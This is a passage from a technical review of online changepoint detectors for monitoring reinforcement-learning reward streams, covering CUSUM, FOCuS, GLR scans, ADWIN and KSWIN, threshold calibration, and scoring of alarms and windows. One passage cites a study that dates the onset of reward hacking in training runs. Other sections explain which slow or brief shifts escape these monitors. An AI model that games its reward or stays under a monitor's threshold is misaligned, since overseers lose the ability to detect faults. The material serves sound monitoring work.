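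One version of the test assumes a known baseline mean and compares it with the average of the most recent k rewards, for every k from 1 to n. Romano and colleagues show that the largest z²/2 over all window lengths equals the largest CUSUM log-likelihood statistic over all possible post-change means. Trying every window length is therefore the same test as running CUSUM for every possible shift.

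A direct scan takes a lot of computation because it makes n − 1 comparisons after the nth reward, which adds up to about 500 billion over a stream of one million rewards. Romano and colleagues' FOCuS (Functional Online CuSUM) algorithm finds the same maximum without checking every split.

FOCuS works because most splits can never become the best fit. For any assumed pair of means, one before the change and one after, some split fits the rewards best. A new reward changes every earlier split's score for those means by the same amount, so their order stays the same. If a split is not currently the best for any pair of means, it never will be, so FOCuS deletes it permanently.

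If one plots the cumulative total of the rewards against time and stretches a rubber band around the points, the remaining splits are at the corners of the band. If the rewards are independent draws from a continuous distribution that does not change, the expected number of remaining splits after n rewards is at most log n + 1 for each direction of change, which is fewer than 15 after a million rewards. In the tests by Romano and colleagues, FOCuS processed a million observations in under a second on an ordinary computer. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection for Exponential Family* (2023) reduces the work further, so that the average computation per observation no longer grows with the length of the stream.

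Romano and colleagues also compared FOCuS with simpler detectors on simulated normal data with a known baseline mean. They set every threshold so that a false alarm occurred after one million observations on average. Ten CUSUM detectors, each designed for a different shift size, were together slightly faster than FOCuS when the actual shift matched one of those sizes, because they could use a lower threshold. FOCuS could be substantially faster for shifts between those sizes. The differences were small with twenty CUSUM detectors. MOSUM was noticeably slower than the other methods, even with twenty window lengths running at once. An operator who roughly knows the likely shifts can get most of the benefit of a full scan from a modest set of CUSUM detectors.

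When a scan estimates the baseline mean during monitoring, the number of normal rewards before the change limits its expected signal. If the mean shifts by δ standard deviations after τ normal rewards, the expected signal levels off near τδ²/2, however long the shift lasts. With 100 normal rewards and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, that limit is only 0.5, because 100 rewards are too few to estimate the old mean precisely enough to distinguish it from the new one. In simulations by Romano and colleagues, estimating the mean during monitoring worked much better than relying on a small training sample. For very small shifts, however, a fixed mean from a large sample worked better.

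*focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents R and Python software for FOCuS, including a version for success-or-failure rewards. In its introductory example, the mean rises by one standard deviation after 100 observations, and the alarm comes at observation 141. The software reports twice the log-likelihood ratio, so the example's threshold of 20 corresponds to |z| = 4.5. An operator who enters a threshold from the z²/2 scale without doubling it will get far too many false alarms.

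### Why testing at every step needs a higher threshold

If nothing has changed, a single comparison has a 0.27% chance of giving |z| ≥ 3. A monitor that tests after every reward will therefore get an average of 27 such results in 10,000 rewards. These results tend to come in runs because neighbouring windows share most of their rewards, so there are fewer than 27 separate false alarms, but still too many for most purposes.

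A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 5% across 10,000 tests, each test may have a risk of only 0.0005%, which raises the threshold to |z| = 4.56. To detect a shift of half a standard deviation, each of the two adjacent windows must then hold 167 rewards instead of 72. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, each must hold about 4,200 instead of 1,800. The correction is too cautious for overlapping windows because it ignores how similar their results are.

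Simulation gives a more accurate threshold. The operator generates many streams without a change, runs the detector on them and adjusts the threshold until false alarms are as rare as required. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test* uses this method to obtain an average run length of 100,000 observations. A fixed threshold can achieve any chosen average run length, but Romano and colleagues note that the threshold must rise over time to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm on an endless stream.

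A GLR scan needs a moderately higher threshold than a single pair of windows because it takes the largest of many values at each step. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection for Gaussian Streams* (Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale, 2026) shows that the required log-likelihood threshold grows roughly as the logarithm of the mean time to a false alarm, as CUSUM's does. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 2.3 to the threshold. If the threshold was 10, this raises the cutoff from |z| = 4.5 to about 5.0. The paper also reviews Lorden's result that the GLR scan's delay approaches the theoretical minimum as false alarms become very rare, even though the size of the shift is not known in advance.

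All these thresholds assume independent rewards. If half of each reward's deviation from the mean carries over to the next reward, the variance of a long window's average is about three times what the formula gives, and |z| exceeds 3 in about 8% of tests instead of 0.27%. This matters for rewards recorded at every time step, like those in HalfCheetah.

One could predict each reward from the previous ones, subtract the prediction, and test what remains. Romano, Ward and colleagues point out that this distorts the first few values after a change, because the predictions for them still depend on rewards from before the change. Their software includes a version of FOCuS that corrects for this, but the operator must know the strength of the correlation or estimate it from a training period.

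### ADWIN and KSWIN

ADWIN and KSWIN come from research on concept drift, in which changing data make a trained model less accurate. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) includes both in a survey of methods that usually monitor a classifier's performance. Both can monitor a stream of rewards instead of the classifier's errors.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) grows its window while the rewards look stable. It repeatedly splits the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If the averages differ by too much, ADWIN reports a change and shortens the window, as Raab, Heusinger and Schleif (2020) explain in *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams*. It resembles a GLR scan that discards old rewards after each detected change.

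ADWIN uses Hoeffding's inequality to set how far apart two windows' averages must be to signal a change. The inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to stray by chance. It holds for any distribution within the bounds, so the operator does not have to estimate a standard deviation, but the resulting threshold is usually higher than necessary. For example, with two windows of 72 episodes each, a baseline success rate of 80%, and a false-alarm probability of 0.27% for a single comparison, the normal approximation requires the success rates to differ by 20 percentage points, while Hoeffding's inequality requires 30.

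KSWIN uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare whole distributions. As Raab and colleagues describe it, KSWIN takes the newest r rewards in a sliding window and draws another r at random from the older rewards in the window. For every possible reward value, it calculates the share of each sample at or below that value. It raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two shares exceeds √(−ln α / r), where α is the significance level.

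Raab and colleagues recommend r = 30, because very large samples would make the test react to trivial differences. To allow for repeated testing, they divide α = 0.05 by 60 and give the result as 0.0001, which requires a gap of 0.55. The correct result is about 0.0008, which requires a gap of only 0.49. Operators who copy these settings may want to check which value the software uses.

Comparing whole distributions can reveal changes that a test of averages would miss. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contrasts ADWIN, which looks for changes in the mean, with KSWIN, which also responds to changes in shape. If an agent that always earned about 5 starts to earn 0 half the time and 10 the other half, its average reward stays at about 5 but the distribution changes.

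This breadth makes KSWIN less sensitive to ordinary mean shifts. For normal rewards, a gap of 0.55 between the true distributions corresponds to a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations. In an adjacent-window test of means with the same sample size and α = 0.0001, the statistic's expected peak reaches the threshold at a shift of about 1.0 standard deviations. Because KSWIN samples at random, two runs on the same rewards can also give different results. Raab and colleagues warn that KSWIN may miss a recurring pattern if both samples happen to contain the same phase of it.

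FOCuS also has a version that looks for changes across the whole reward distribution. It uses several reward levels, records whether each reward falls at or below each level, and scans the resulting yes-or-no sequence for a change at every level. According to Romano, Ward and colleagues, adding the results across levels works best for changes that affect much of the distribution, while taking the largest result works best for changes confined to a small part, such as unusually low rewards.

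### Memory, tuning and behaviour after an alarm

After an alarm, the operator can keep the old baseline to see whether the agent recovers, or restart from the new level. When Romano and colleagues applied FOCuS to server data, they restarted it from the estimated change point. The observations between the change and the alarm then counted towards the new baseline, and the detector could detect another change. The table compares FOCuS with the other tests, assuming a known standard deviation and a persistent shift.

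| Test | Memory | Tuning | Behaviour after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | One sum for each direction and the baseline mean | Slack, threshold and baseline | Keeps rising on average if the shift exceeds the slack; needs a reset and a new baseline to look for another change |
| Fixed reference | The last w rewards and the baseline mean | Window length, threshold and baseline | Stays away from zero until the operator replaces the baseline |
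| Adjacent windows | The last 2w rewards | Window length and threshold | Returns to around zero 2w rewards after the change, then can detect another one without a reset |
| GLR scan | All n cumulative sums in a direct scan; about log n of them with FOCuS | Threshold, and a baseline mean if known | Keeps rising with a known baseline mean, or levels off with an estimated one; can restart from the estimated change point |

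## How alarms and post-change windows are scored

Evaluators score a detector by running it on streams with a known change point, usually one they introduced themselves. Event scoring measures whether an alarm followed the change, how soon it came, and how many other alarms there were. Window scoring divides the stream into blocks, labels the blocks after the change as positive, and measures how well the detector's values separate them from the rest. Event and window scoring can rank the same detectors in opposite orders. *On Matched Filtering for Statistical Change Point Detection* (2020) associates average run length and detection delay with early work on failure detection, and says that more recent work treats each time step as a classification problem.

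### Scoring alarms

Event scoring needs a tolerance, the longest delay that still counts as a detection. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, use it to sort alarms. The first alarm within the tolerance is a true detection, further alarms within it are repeated alarms, and all others are false. The overall score is

(share of changes detected) × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − mean delay/tolerance).

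The share of false alarms excludes repeated alarms. According to Iovine and colleagues, most earlier studies either ignored repeated alarms or counted them as false.

A score has to combine several measures because each is easy to optimise alone. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) points out that a detector finds every change if it raises an alarm at every step, and has no false alarms if it never raises one.

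*CHASM* (2026) uses a stricter rule that gives each run one outcome, based on its first alarm: a hit, an early alarm, a late alarm or no alarm. A detector that alarms too early therefore cannot score a hit later in the same run. This rule suits a system in which the first alarm stops training, whereas the rules of Iovine and colleagues suit a monitor that keeps running after an alarm.

*Change Point Detection with Generative Models* (2026) counts a detection as correct if it falls within a fixed margin before or after the true change. This makes sense for a retrospective search, whose estimate can fall on either side. But an online alarm that comes before the change cannot be a response to it, so an evaluator of online detectors should count it as false.

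A long tolerance also counts more chance alarms as detections. A detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each block of rewards will raise at least one alarm within 40 blocks in about 33% of runs, even if it does not respond to the change at all, compared with about 10% of runs within 10 blocks.

### Scoring windows

Window scoring gives each block one value, such as its largest CUSUM statistic or log-likelihood ratio. At a given threshold, recall is the share of positive blocks whose values reach it, and precision is the share of blocks reaching it that are positive.

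The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of negative blocks that reach the threshold. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) interprets the area under this curve, or AUC, as the probability that a randomly chosen positive block has a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one. Ties count as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random values give 0.5 on average.

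The AUC is computed without a threshold, so it cannot show whether the detector would ever have raised an alarm. It also does not depend on the order of the blocks in time.

### A stream of 100 windows

Suppose 1,000 episodes form 100 scoring windows of 10 episodes each, and the mean reward drops permanently after the 60th window. The first 60 windows are then negative and the remaining 40 are positive.

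An adjacent-window test reacts in the 61st scoring window, stays high for five scoring windows, and then returns to normal because both of its comparison windows contain only post-change rewards. A CUSUM without resets starts rising at the change, crosses its threshold in the 63rd scoring window, and keeps rising. Neither raises a false alarm.

| | Adjacent-window test | CUSUM without a reset |
|---|---|---|
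| First alarm | 61st window | 63rd window |
| Delay, in windows | 1 | 3 |
| Event score with a tolerance of 10 windows | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Window precision | 100% | 100% |
| Window recall | 5/40 = 12.5% | 38/40 = 95% |
| AUC | about 0.56 | close to 1 |

The adjacent-window test's five high windows outrank every negative window. Its other 35 positive windows score like negative ones, so each has an even chance of outranking a given negative window. The AUC is therefore (5/40) × 1 + (35/40) × 0.5 = 0.5625. In general, if m of n positive windows outrank every negative window and the rest score like negative ones, the AUC is 1/2 + m/(2n).

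The adjacent-window test performs best on event scoring but is far behind on window scoring, with an AUC of 0.56. Someone who wants to stop a faulty training run quickly would still choose it.

Now suppose a detector stays at normal levels until the 96th window and is high for the last five. It has the same window precision, recall and AUC as the adjacent-window test, but its alarm comes 35 windows later.

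*OOD-RL-Bench* found a similar conflict in tests with nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simulated landing craft. The detector with the highest average AUC, 0.874, compared each new state with the predictions of a learned model. It was also the slowest of the eight detectors, with an average delay of 272 steps out of a possible 334. For one fault, which altered the craft's motion only when it fired its main engine, this detector had the best AUC but raised no alarms in the 20 episodes. CUSUM was the fastest for that fault, but its AUC was only 0.47.

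Part of this difference comes from the thresholds. The model-based detector's threshold was the highest score it produced on normal data, while most of the others used a high percentile of their normal scores. A lower threshold would have shortened its delay without changing its AUC.

Rankings also change with the metric in other fields. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) compared an alarm-based metric with F1, which combines precision and recall over individual time points. Several methods ranked differently under the two metrics, including some that had made no predictions.

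### What the positive label means

In the 100-window example, a positive label means that rewards differ from the baseline. An adjacent-window test instead measures whether rewards have changed recently, and by that standard its normal values in the last 35 windows are correct. To compare it with CUSUM as a change detector, an evaluator could label only the first few windows after the change as positive and leave out the later ones.

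Windows that straddle the change are hard to label under either meaning. Suppose a window of 50 rewards contains 10 from after the change. If it is labelled positive, the detector is expected to raise an alarm on very little evidence, but if it is labelled negative, a correct detection counts as a false alarm. *Empirical Transfer Operators and Finite-Sample Change Detection for Noisy Expanding Interval Maps* (2026) leaves such windows out and starts scoring at the first window entirely after the change.

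This is reasonable for recall but can distort delay. The paper measures delay from the change to the start of the window that triggers the alarm. An operator has to wait for that window to fill, so the alarm arrives one window length later than the reported delay.

Leaving out straddling windows can also discard the fastest detections. *Conditional Calibration Contracts under Coupled Load* (2026) ran CUSUM on four-second windows of a performance measure whose labels arrived one second late. A window therefore took five seconds to fill with post-change data, but the fastest detection at one threshold came after 3.4 seconds.

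Sometimes the change point is uncertain. Wang and colleagues dated the start of reward hacking with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common date. In one run, reasonable dates ranged from step 301 to step 443, so an alarm at step 400 could be 99 steps late or 43 steps early. Reporting the delay for several plausible dates would show how much it depends on the date chosen.

### Where the change falls in the run

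The position of the change affects both kinds of scoring, even if the detector behaves identically. The table again assumes a detector that is high for the first five windows after the change. The last column is for a detector with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in each window.

| Last window before the change | Positive windows | Window recall | AUC | Chance of a false alarm before the change |
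|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 80 | 6.25% | 0.53 | 18% |
| 60th | 40 | 12.5% | 0.56 | 45% |
| 90th | 10 | 50% | 0.75 | 60% |

A later change makes this detector look better under window scoring, but it makes any detector with false alarms look worse under a rule like the one in *CHASM*, where an early alarm decides the outcome.

Precision also depends on the share of windows that are positive, so the area under the precision-recall curve means little without that share. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) recommends this area when anomalies are rare, because the large number of normal time points can hide many false alarms in the ROC curve. But positives are often common after a permanent change. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, about two-thirds of each episode came after the fault, so an uninformative detector would get a precision-recall area of about 0.67 on the whole episode. In the 100-window example, it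 would get about 0.40.

### Resetting after an alarm

How CUSUM is handled after an alarm can matter more than its slack or threshold. An example is a one-sided CUSUM with slack k = 0.5 and threshold h = 5, applied to 1,000 episodes in which reward drops permanently by one standard deviation after episode 600.

If the operator never resets the sum, it rises by about 0.5 per episode and ends near 200, producing one long alarm and an AUC close to 1. If the operator resets the sum after each alarm but keeps the baseline, a new alarm comes about every 10 episodes, for a total of about 38 by the end of the run. If the operator also estimates a new baseline from post-change rewards, the sum returns to normal after the first alarm, and window recall falls as it does for the adjacent-window test.

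The 38 alarms are especially hard to score. A rule that counts every repeat as false gives a precision of about 3%. The rules of Iovine and colleagues help only a little. With a tolerance of 100 episodes, about eight alarms count as repeats, but about 29 come after the tolerance has expired and count as false, even though rewards are still low. For a permanent change, an evaluator should either stop counting after the first detection or treat every later alarm in the run as a repeat.

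*CUSP* (2026), a hazard detector for off-road vehicles, resets its CUSUM after each crossing and counts each crossing as one alarm. This fits a series of separate hazards with normal driving in between. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva report repeated alarms separately from false alarms, which shows how much work a detector would create for an operator.

A sum left over from before the change can also make a detector look faster than it is. *OOD-RL-Bench* measures delay up to the first value above the threshold after the fault begins. If an earlier false alarm has left a CUSUM above its threshold when the fault begins, its measured delay is zero. A scorer can avoid this by requiring a new crossing after the change or by recording the run as an early alarm.

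### Overlapping windows and undetected runs

Overlapping windows make results look more precise than they are. If a window of 50 rewards moves forward one reward at a time, 1,000 post-change rewards produce 951 windows, of which at most 20 do not overlap. If 80% of the windows reach the threshold, the standard error of that figure would be 1.3 percentage points with 951 independent windows, but 8.9 with 20.

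CUSUM's sum carries over from one window to the next, so even separate windows are not independent. The safest unit of analysis is the whole run. *Empirical Transfer Operators* used 100 simulated runs with 191 post-change windows in each, which gives 100 independent results rather than 19,100. *OOD-RL-Bench* calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes.

Undetected runs have no delay to average. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva leave them out of the mean and state how many runs had a detection. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) also averages only over detected changes, and notes that this average does not penalise misses. *OOD-RL-Bench* instead gives an undetected fault the longest possible delay, 334 steps.

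The way missed changes are scored can reverse a comparison between detectors. Suppose one detector finds the change in 4 of 20 runs, after 10 steps each time, and another finds it in all 20 runs after 60 steps. Averaged over detected runs, the delays are 10 and 60 steps. If each miss counts as 334 steps, the averages are 269 and 60. The 269 depends heavily on when the evaluator ended the run. With only 100 steps after the change, each miss would count as 100 and the average would be 82.

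The gap is also large in real data. In Itkin's *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), delays are 11 to 13 tokens among detected cases, but 56 to 66 tokens when misses are counted as the maximum delay.

A mean delay should therefore always appear beside the share of runs detected. Reporting the share detected by several deadlines is clearer still. In the example, the first detector finds 20% of changes within 10 steps and no more by step 60, while the second finds none within 10 steps and all of them within 60. Continuing the runs past step 60 does not change these figures.

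### Setting the threshold without using the change

An operator has to choose a threshold before any change happens, so an evaluator should do the same. *On Matched Filtering* reports, among other measures, the best F1 score over all thresholds. That score uses a threshold chosen in hindsight, so it is usually higher than an operator could expect.

*What Changed?* (2026) used a sounder procedure. It searched for settings at which each detector raised no false alarms on streams without a change, then tested the detectors on separate streams with changes. This revealed problems that default settings can hide. DDM and EDDM, which monitor a classifier's errors, raised false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley avoided them only at a threshold so high that it missed every change in one family of streams.

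The data used to set the threshold must be separate from the data used to estimate the false-alarm rate. In *Conditional Calibration Contracts*, a CUSUM threshold of 0.3 gave five false alarms when the baseline included data from the run under test, and eight when it did not. The paper therefore makes no claim about the false-alarm rate in future use.

A few runs without a false alarm cannot establish that the false-alarm rate is low. If n independent runs without a change produce no alarm, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a false alarm per run is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) (Şenol, 2026, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*). This limit is 22% for 12 runs, and it takes 59 runs to bring it down to 5%.

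Clean runs should match the test runs in length, stage of training, and everything else except the change. Alarms from before the change are a weaker check, because an agent's rewards may vary more early in training than later.

*OOD-RL-Bench* shows that AUC can be misleading without a matched comparison. It took clean episodes and labelled the last two-thirds positive, as if a fault had begun. The AUC should have been about 0.5, but it was 0.64 for CUSUM and 0.81 for a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, because their scores tended to rise during an episode even when nothing was wrong. In episodes with real faults, the trajectory detector's average AUC was 0.90. It fell to 0.54 when the benchmark compared each score after a fault with the score at the same time step in a matching clean episode, which means that almost all of the detector's apparent success came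 from scores rising over time.

### Comparing delay at the same false-alarm rate

Once each detector has a threshold set from clean data, the fairest way to compare detectors is by their detection delay at the same false-alarm rate. That rate has to be defined first. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists the chance of a false alarm by a fixed deadline and the chance of one at any time as separate criteria, and average run length is a third option. Because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every test, *Empirical Transfer Operators* reports both the rate per window and the chance of any false alarm in the period.

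*InDiD* (2021) varies the threshold and plots mean delay against mean time to a false alarm. Its main measure of quality is the area under this curve. The curve itself is more useful to an operator, because the area includes thresholds that nobody would choose. An operator who can tolerate one false alarm per 1,000 episodes needs to know the delay at that rate, and the detector that is faster there may well be slower at other rates.

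Dividing the mean time between false alarms by the mean delay is less reliable. Iovine and colleagues examined a measure that multiplies this ratio by the share of changes detected. It is undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms, so it cannot score the best detectors. It was also unstable. DDM scored 29.6 and CUSUM 14.2 when they monitored the errors of one classifier, but with another classifier on the same data, DDM scored 1.1 and CUSUM 40.4.

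## Why small, slow and short-lived changes are missed

A detector raises an alarm only when the evidence for a change outweighs the noise. A small change provides little evidence per reward, a slow one can gradually shift the baseline against which new rewards are compared, and a short one may end before enough evidence has built up.

### The delay for a small shift

For a shift of d in normal rewards with standard deviation s, and a mean time to a false alarm of A, the earlier delay formula for CUSUM becomes

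delay ≈ 2s² ln(A)/d².

Halving the shift quadruples the delay. With A = 10,000, the delay is 18 rewards for a shift of one standard deviation, 74 for half a standard deviation and about 1,840 for a tenth of a standard deviation.

The formula holds in the limit of very rare false alarms, and it overestimates the delay for small shifts. Siegmund's approximation gives delays of 15, 49 and 605 rewards for a one-sided CUSUM with the best slack for each shift and an actual mean of 10,000 rewards between false alarms. At 1,000 episodes a day, 605 episodes still take more than 14 hours.

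If the shift is a fall in reward, a smaller fall leads to a larger total loss of reward before the alarm. The loss is about 15 standard deviations of reward for the largest of these shifts, 25 for the middle one and 60 for the smallest.

Averaging the rewards before testing them does not shorten the delay. Averaging over batches of 100 episodes turns a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation into one of a full standard deviation, but CUSUM then needs about six batches to detect it, which is again about 600 episodes. Reducing the noise in each reward shortens the delay, because the delay in the formula depends on s². An operator of a frozen agent might do this by testing it on the same starting conditions every time.

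### When the shift is smaller than the slack

The delays above assume that the operator guessed the size of the shift correctly. If the mean moves by δ standard deviations, the CUSUM sum changes by δ − k per reward on average. With k = 0.5, a shift of 0.3 gives an average change of −0.2, so the sum tends to fall even after the shift. An alarm then requires a run of rewards that happens to push the sum up to the threshold. False alarms arise the same way, though the shift makes such runs more common.

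The table shows a one-sided CUSUM's mean detection delays, calculated with Siegmund's approximation. Each row uses a threshold that gives an average of 10,000 rewards between false alarms.

| Slack k | Threshold h | Delay, shift of 0.1 | Delay, shift of 0.5 | Delay, shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38.9 | 605 | 87 | 42 |
| 0.25 | 13.1 | 1,490 | 49 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 2,820 | 73 | 15 |

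As Bourazas notes, a CUSUM with a small slack suits small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones. Here, the smallest slack cuts the detection delay for a shift of 0.1 from 2,820 rewards to 605, but nearly triples the delay for a shift of one standard deviation.

Wu and Yang (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models*, study a CUSUM that uses the correct distribution before the change but the wrong one after it. They prove that the delay is at most about

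log A / [D(f₁‖f₀) − D(f₁‖g)]

when false alarms are rare. Here f₁ is the true distribution after the change, g is the one that the detector assumes, and A is the threshold on the likelihood ratio. The bound requires the true post-change rewards to be closer to the assumed distribution than to the normal one. For normal rewards, the denominator equals 2k(δ − k), which is positive only if the shift exceeds the slack. For example, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 that faces a shift of 0.6 has a bound of 92 rewards at A = 10,000, compared with 51 for the correct model.

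Wu and Yang also show that using the wrong model does not affect the usual guarantee on false alarms, which depends only on rewards from before the change. An operator can therefore discover that the slack is too large only by testing with shifts of realistic size, not from test runs without a shift.

The same problem can arise with any scoring formula, including one for the wrong type of distribution. Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, require only that the score average below zero before the change and above zero after it. They define a loss that adds the delay to a penalty for early alarms, which is larger the earlier the alarm. When that penalty is heavy, the loss is inversely proportional to the difference between a measure of how distinct the change is and a mismatch term, which is subtracted from it. The mismatch term compares the real post-change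 data with the runs of normal data most likely to cause a false alarm, and is zero when the score is the correct log-likelihood ratio.

In simulations, Cooper and Meyn shifted the mean of normal data but scored it with formulas for the Laplace and Cauchy distributions. Their approximation of the cost differed from the simulated cost by a nearly constant amount. They also found that when the chance of a change at each step is known, the best score under their criterion is slightly higher than the log-likelihood ratio. A 2% chance per step would lower a slack of 0.5 to about 0.48, so knowing how often changes occur barely alters the design.

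### Several CUSUMs in parallel

A set of CUSUMs with different slacks, like the ones Romano and colleagues compared with FOCuS, covers a range of shift sizes. Each detector needs a higher threshold than it would alone, because every extra detector adds its own false alarms. If an operator runs all three slacks from the table and responds to the first alarm, giving each detector a mean of 30,000 rewards between false alarms keeps the combined mean at about 10,000 or more. The delays are then at most about 811, 58 and 17 rewards for shifts of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, compared with 605, 49 and 15 for the best single detector in each case. These delays are at most about a third longer, which is a modest increase for covering a tenfold range of shifts. The smallest shift is still slow to detect, because each reward carries little evidence of it whatever the slack.

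### A baseline that follows the drift

While an agent is still training, operators often let the baseline follow the agent's rewards. A common method replaces the baseline after each reward with 99% of its old value plus 1% of the new reward, so the weight w on the newest reward is 0.01.

If the mean reward drifts by c standard deviations per step and each update closes a fraction w of the gap between the mean and the baseline, the gap settles at c/w, where the drift adds as much as the update removes. With w = 0.01, a drift of 0.001 per step leaves the baseline only 0.1 standard deviations behind. With a slack of 0.5, the CUSUM sum then falls by 0.4 per reward on average, however long the drift lasts. The mean reward can therefore move by ten standard deviations over 10,000 steps without the sum ever tending to rise.

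With h = 5, and ignoring noise in the baseline, chance alarms still occur, but every 415 rewards on average instead of every 938. An operator who counted alarms over several thousand rewards might notice the increase, but no single alarm would look different from an ordinary false one.

Evidence accumulates on average only if the drift is faster than wk, which here is one standard deviation every 200 steps. The baseline also absorbs some sudden shifts. After a jump of δ, the gap from the baseline shrinks by 1% per step, and the sum tends to rise only until the gap falls to the slack k. A jump of one standard deviation can add about 15 to the sum, well above the threshold h = 5, but a jump of 0.6 standard deviations adds less than 1. On average, the sum reaches 5 only for jumps above about 0.75 standard deviations.

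A frozen baseline lets the detector catch the same drift of 0.001 per step. Without noise, the mean passes the slack at step 500 and the sum reaches 5 by about step 600. Noise usually triggers the alarm much sooner. But if the detector also watches for increases, it will raise an alarm when an agent improves at that rate, which a detector with an adaptive baseline would ignore.

Longer windows are a compromise for agents that are still learning. With two adjacent windows of w rewards each, a steady drift of c separates their averages by cw, and the expected test statistic is

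z = cw√(w/2).

For a drift of 0.001, windows of 50 rewards give an expected z of only 0.25, while windows of 262 give 3. The expected z does not fade while the drift continues, as it does after a sudden shift. Long windows are slower to respond to sudden jumps, however. After a jump of one standard deviation, the expected z takes about 69 rewards to reach 3 with windows of 262, compared with 30 with windows of 50.

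### Gradual corruption of a robot's observations

Slow changes can escape even a frozen baseline if they stay too small for too long. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) corrupted the observations of four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, including HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. The study monitored the error of a model that predicted each next observation, and did not monitor rewards. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the first 300 were clean and supplied the baseline. After that, Hong added a growing offset to the robot's velocity readings, at 16 rates, with 80 episodes per setting.

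The three kinds of detector flagged prediction errors that were high on average, unusually variable, or above a high percentile of the baseline. With all three, the detection rate rose steeply from near 0% to near 100% as the drift became faster. In HalfCheetah, the drift rate at which this rise occurred ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 per step, depending on the detector's settings. Over the 700 corrupted steps, those rates produce final offsets of 0.21 and 2.8.

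A larger prediction model reduced the average error in HalfCheetah from 0.254 to 0.145 but hardly changed the detectable rate of drift. Hong attributes this to the detector's scaling, which divides each error by the baseline's standard deviation. Hopper had the lowest prediction error of the four robots but needed the fastest drift for detection, so an operator cannot infer the detector's sensitivity from the model's accuracy.

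Hong also tried an offset that followed a sine wave with a period of 100 steps, and reports almost no detections at any amplitude up to 0.5. Hong attributes this to positive and negative offsets cancelling out, which is doubtful because the monitor squares each prediction error and one of the detectors does no smoothing over time. The sine wave may have been harder to detect than the growing offset partly because it was smaller. At an intensity of 0.01, the growing offset reaches 7 by the end of the episode, while the sine wave never exceeds 0.01. The lack of detections is also hard to reconcile with Hong's finding that detectors raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of nearly drift-free episodes with Walker2d, a two-legged robot. The experiment gives good evidence of a threshold for steady drift, but much weaker evidence that periodic drift is undetectable in principle.

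Hong rejects CUSUM for this task because it raised false alarms in more than 95% of episodes without drift. The threshold may have contributed as much to this as the method. A two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would raise a false alarm in about 88% of 1,000-step episodes even if the data were independent and the baseline perfect. Correlated errors could easily account for the rest. Setting the threshold from episodes without drift would test CUSUM more fairly.

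In Hopper, with a drift of 0.05 per step, the robot fell after an average of 25 steps, too soon for the detectors, which needed about 50 steps of corrupted data. The robot also fell in about half of the episodes with almost no drift, so the corruption did not cause every fall. Monitoring total reward per episode should reveal the falls, but only after they have happened.

### Changes that end before the alarm

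With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a shift of one standard deviation raises the CUSUM by an average of 0.5 per reward, so it must last about ten rewards for the average CUSUM to reach the threshold. In general, a shift of δ standard deviations must last about h/(δ − k) rewards, which is only two rewards for a shift of three standard deviations.

Noise makes this limit inexact. If the sum starts at zero, a one-standard-deviation shift has at least a 13% chance of causing an alarm before it ends if it lasts 5 rewards, at least 50% if it lasts 10, and at least 87% if it lasts 20. Once the rewards return to normal, the sum falls by 0.5 per reward, so a shift that raised it to 2.5 has little effect on it after another five rewards.

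Settings that help detect small shifts make short-lived ones harder to detect. A CUSUM with a slack of 0.05 and a threshold of 38.9 detects a one-standard-deviation shift only if it lasts about 41 rewards. A long window similarly dilutes a short change. If the same shift lasts only 10 rewards and the baseline is fixed, the expected z is 3.2 for a 10-reward window that covers the change exactly, 1.0 for a 100-reward window, and 0.33 for a 900-reward window, which is long enough to detect a permanent shift of 0.1.

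Totalling rewards by episode also hides brief faults. If steps are independent, ten rewards that are each one standard deviation below normal lower the total for a 1,000-step episode by only about a third of that total's standard deviation. To catch such faults, an operator needs a detector that runs on individual steps, with a short memory and a threshold that allows for the much larger number of tests.

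### Learners that erase the signal

A permanent change in the environment can affect the monitored stream only briefly. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, using classifiers that keep learning. Their monitor received a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one, rather than a reward. Most of their tests used an adaptive random forest, a group of ten decision trees that updates with every example and replaces trees when an internal detector signals a change.

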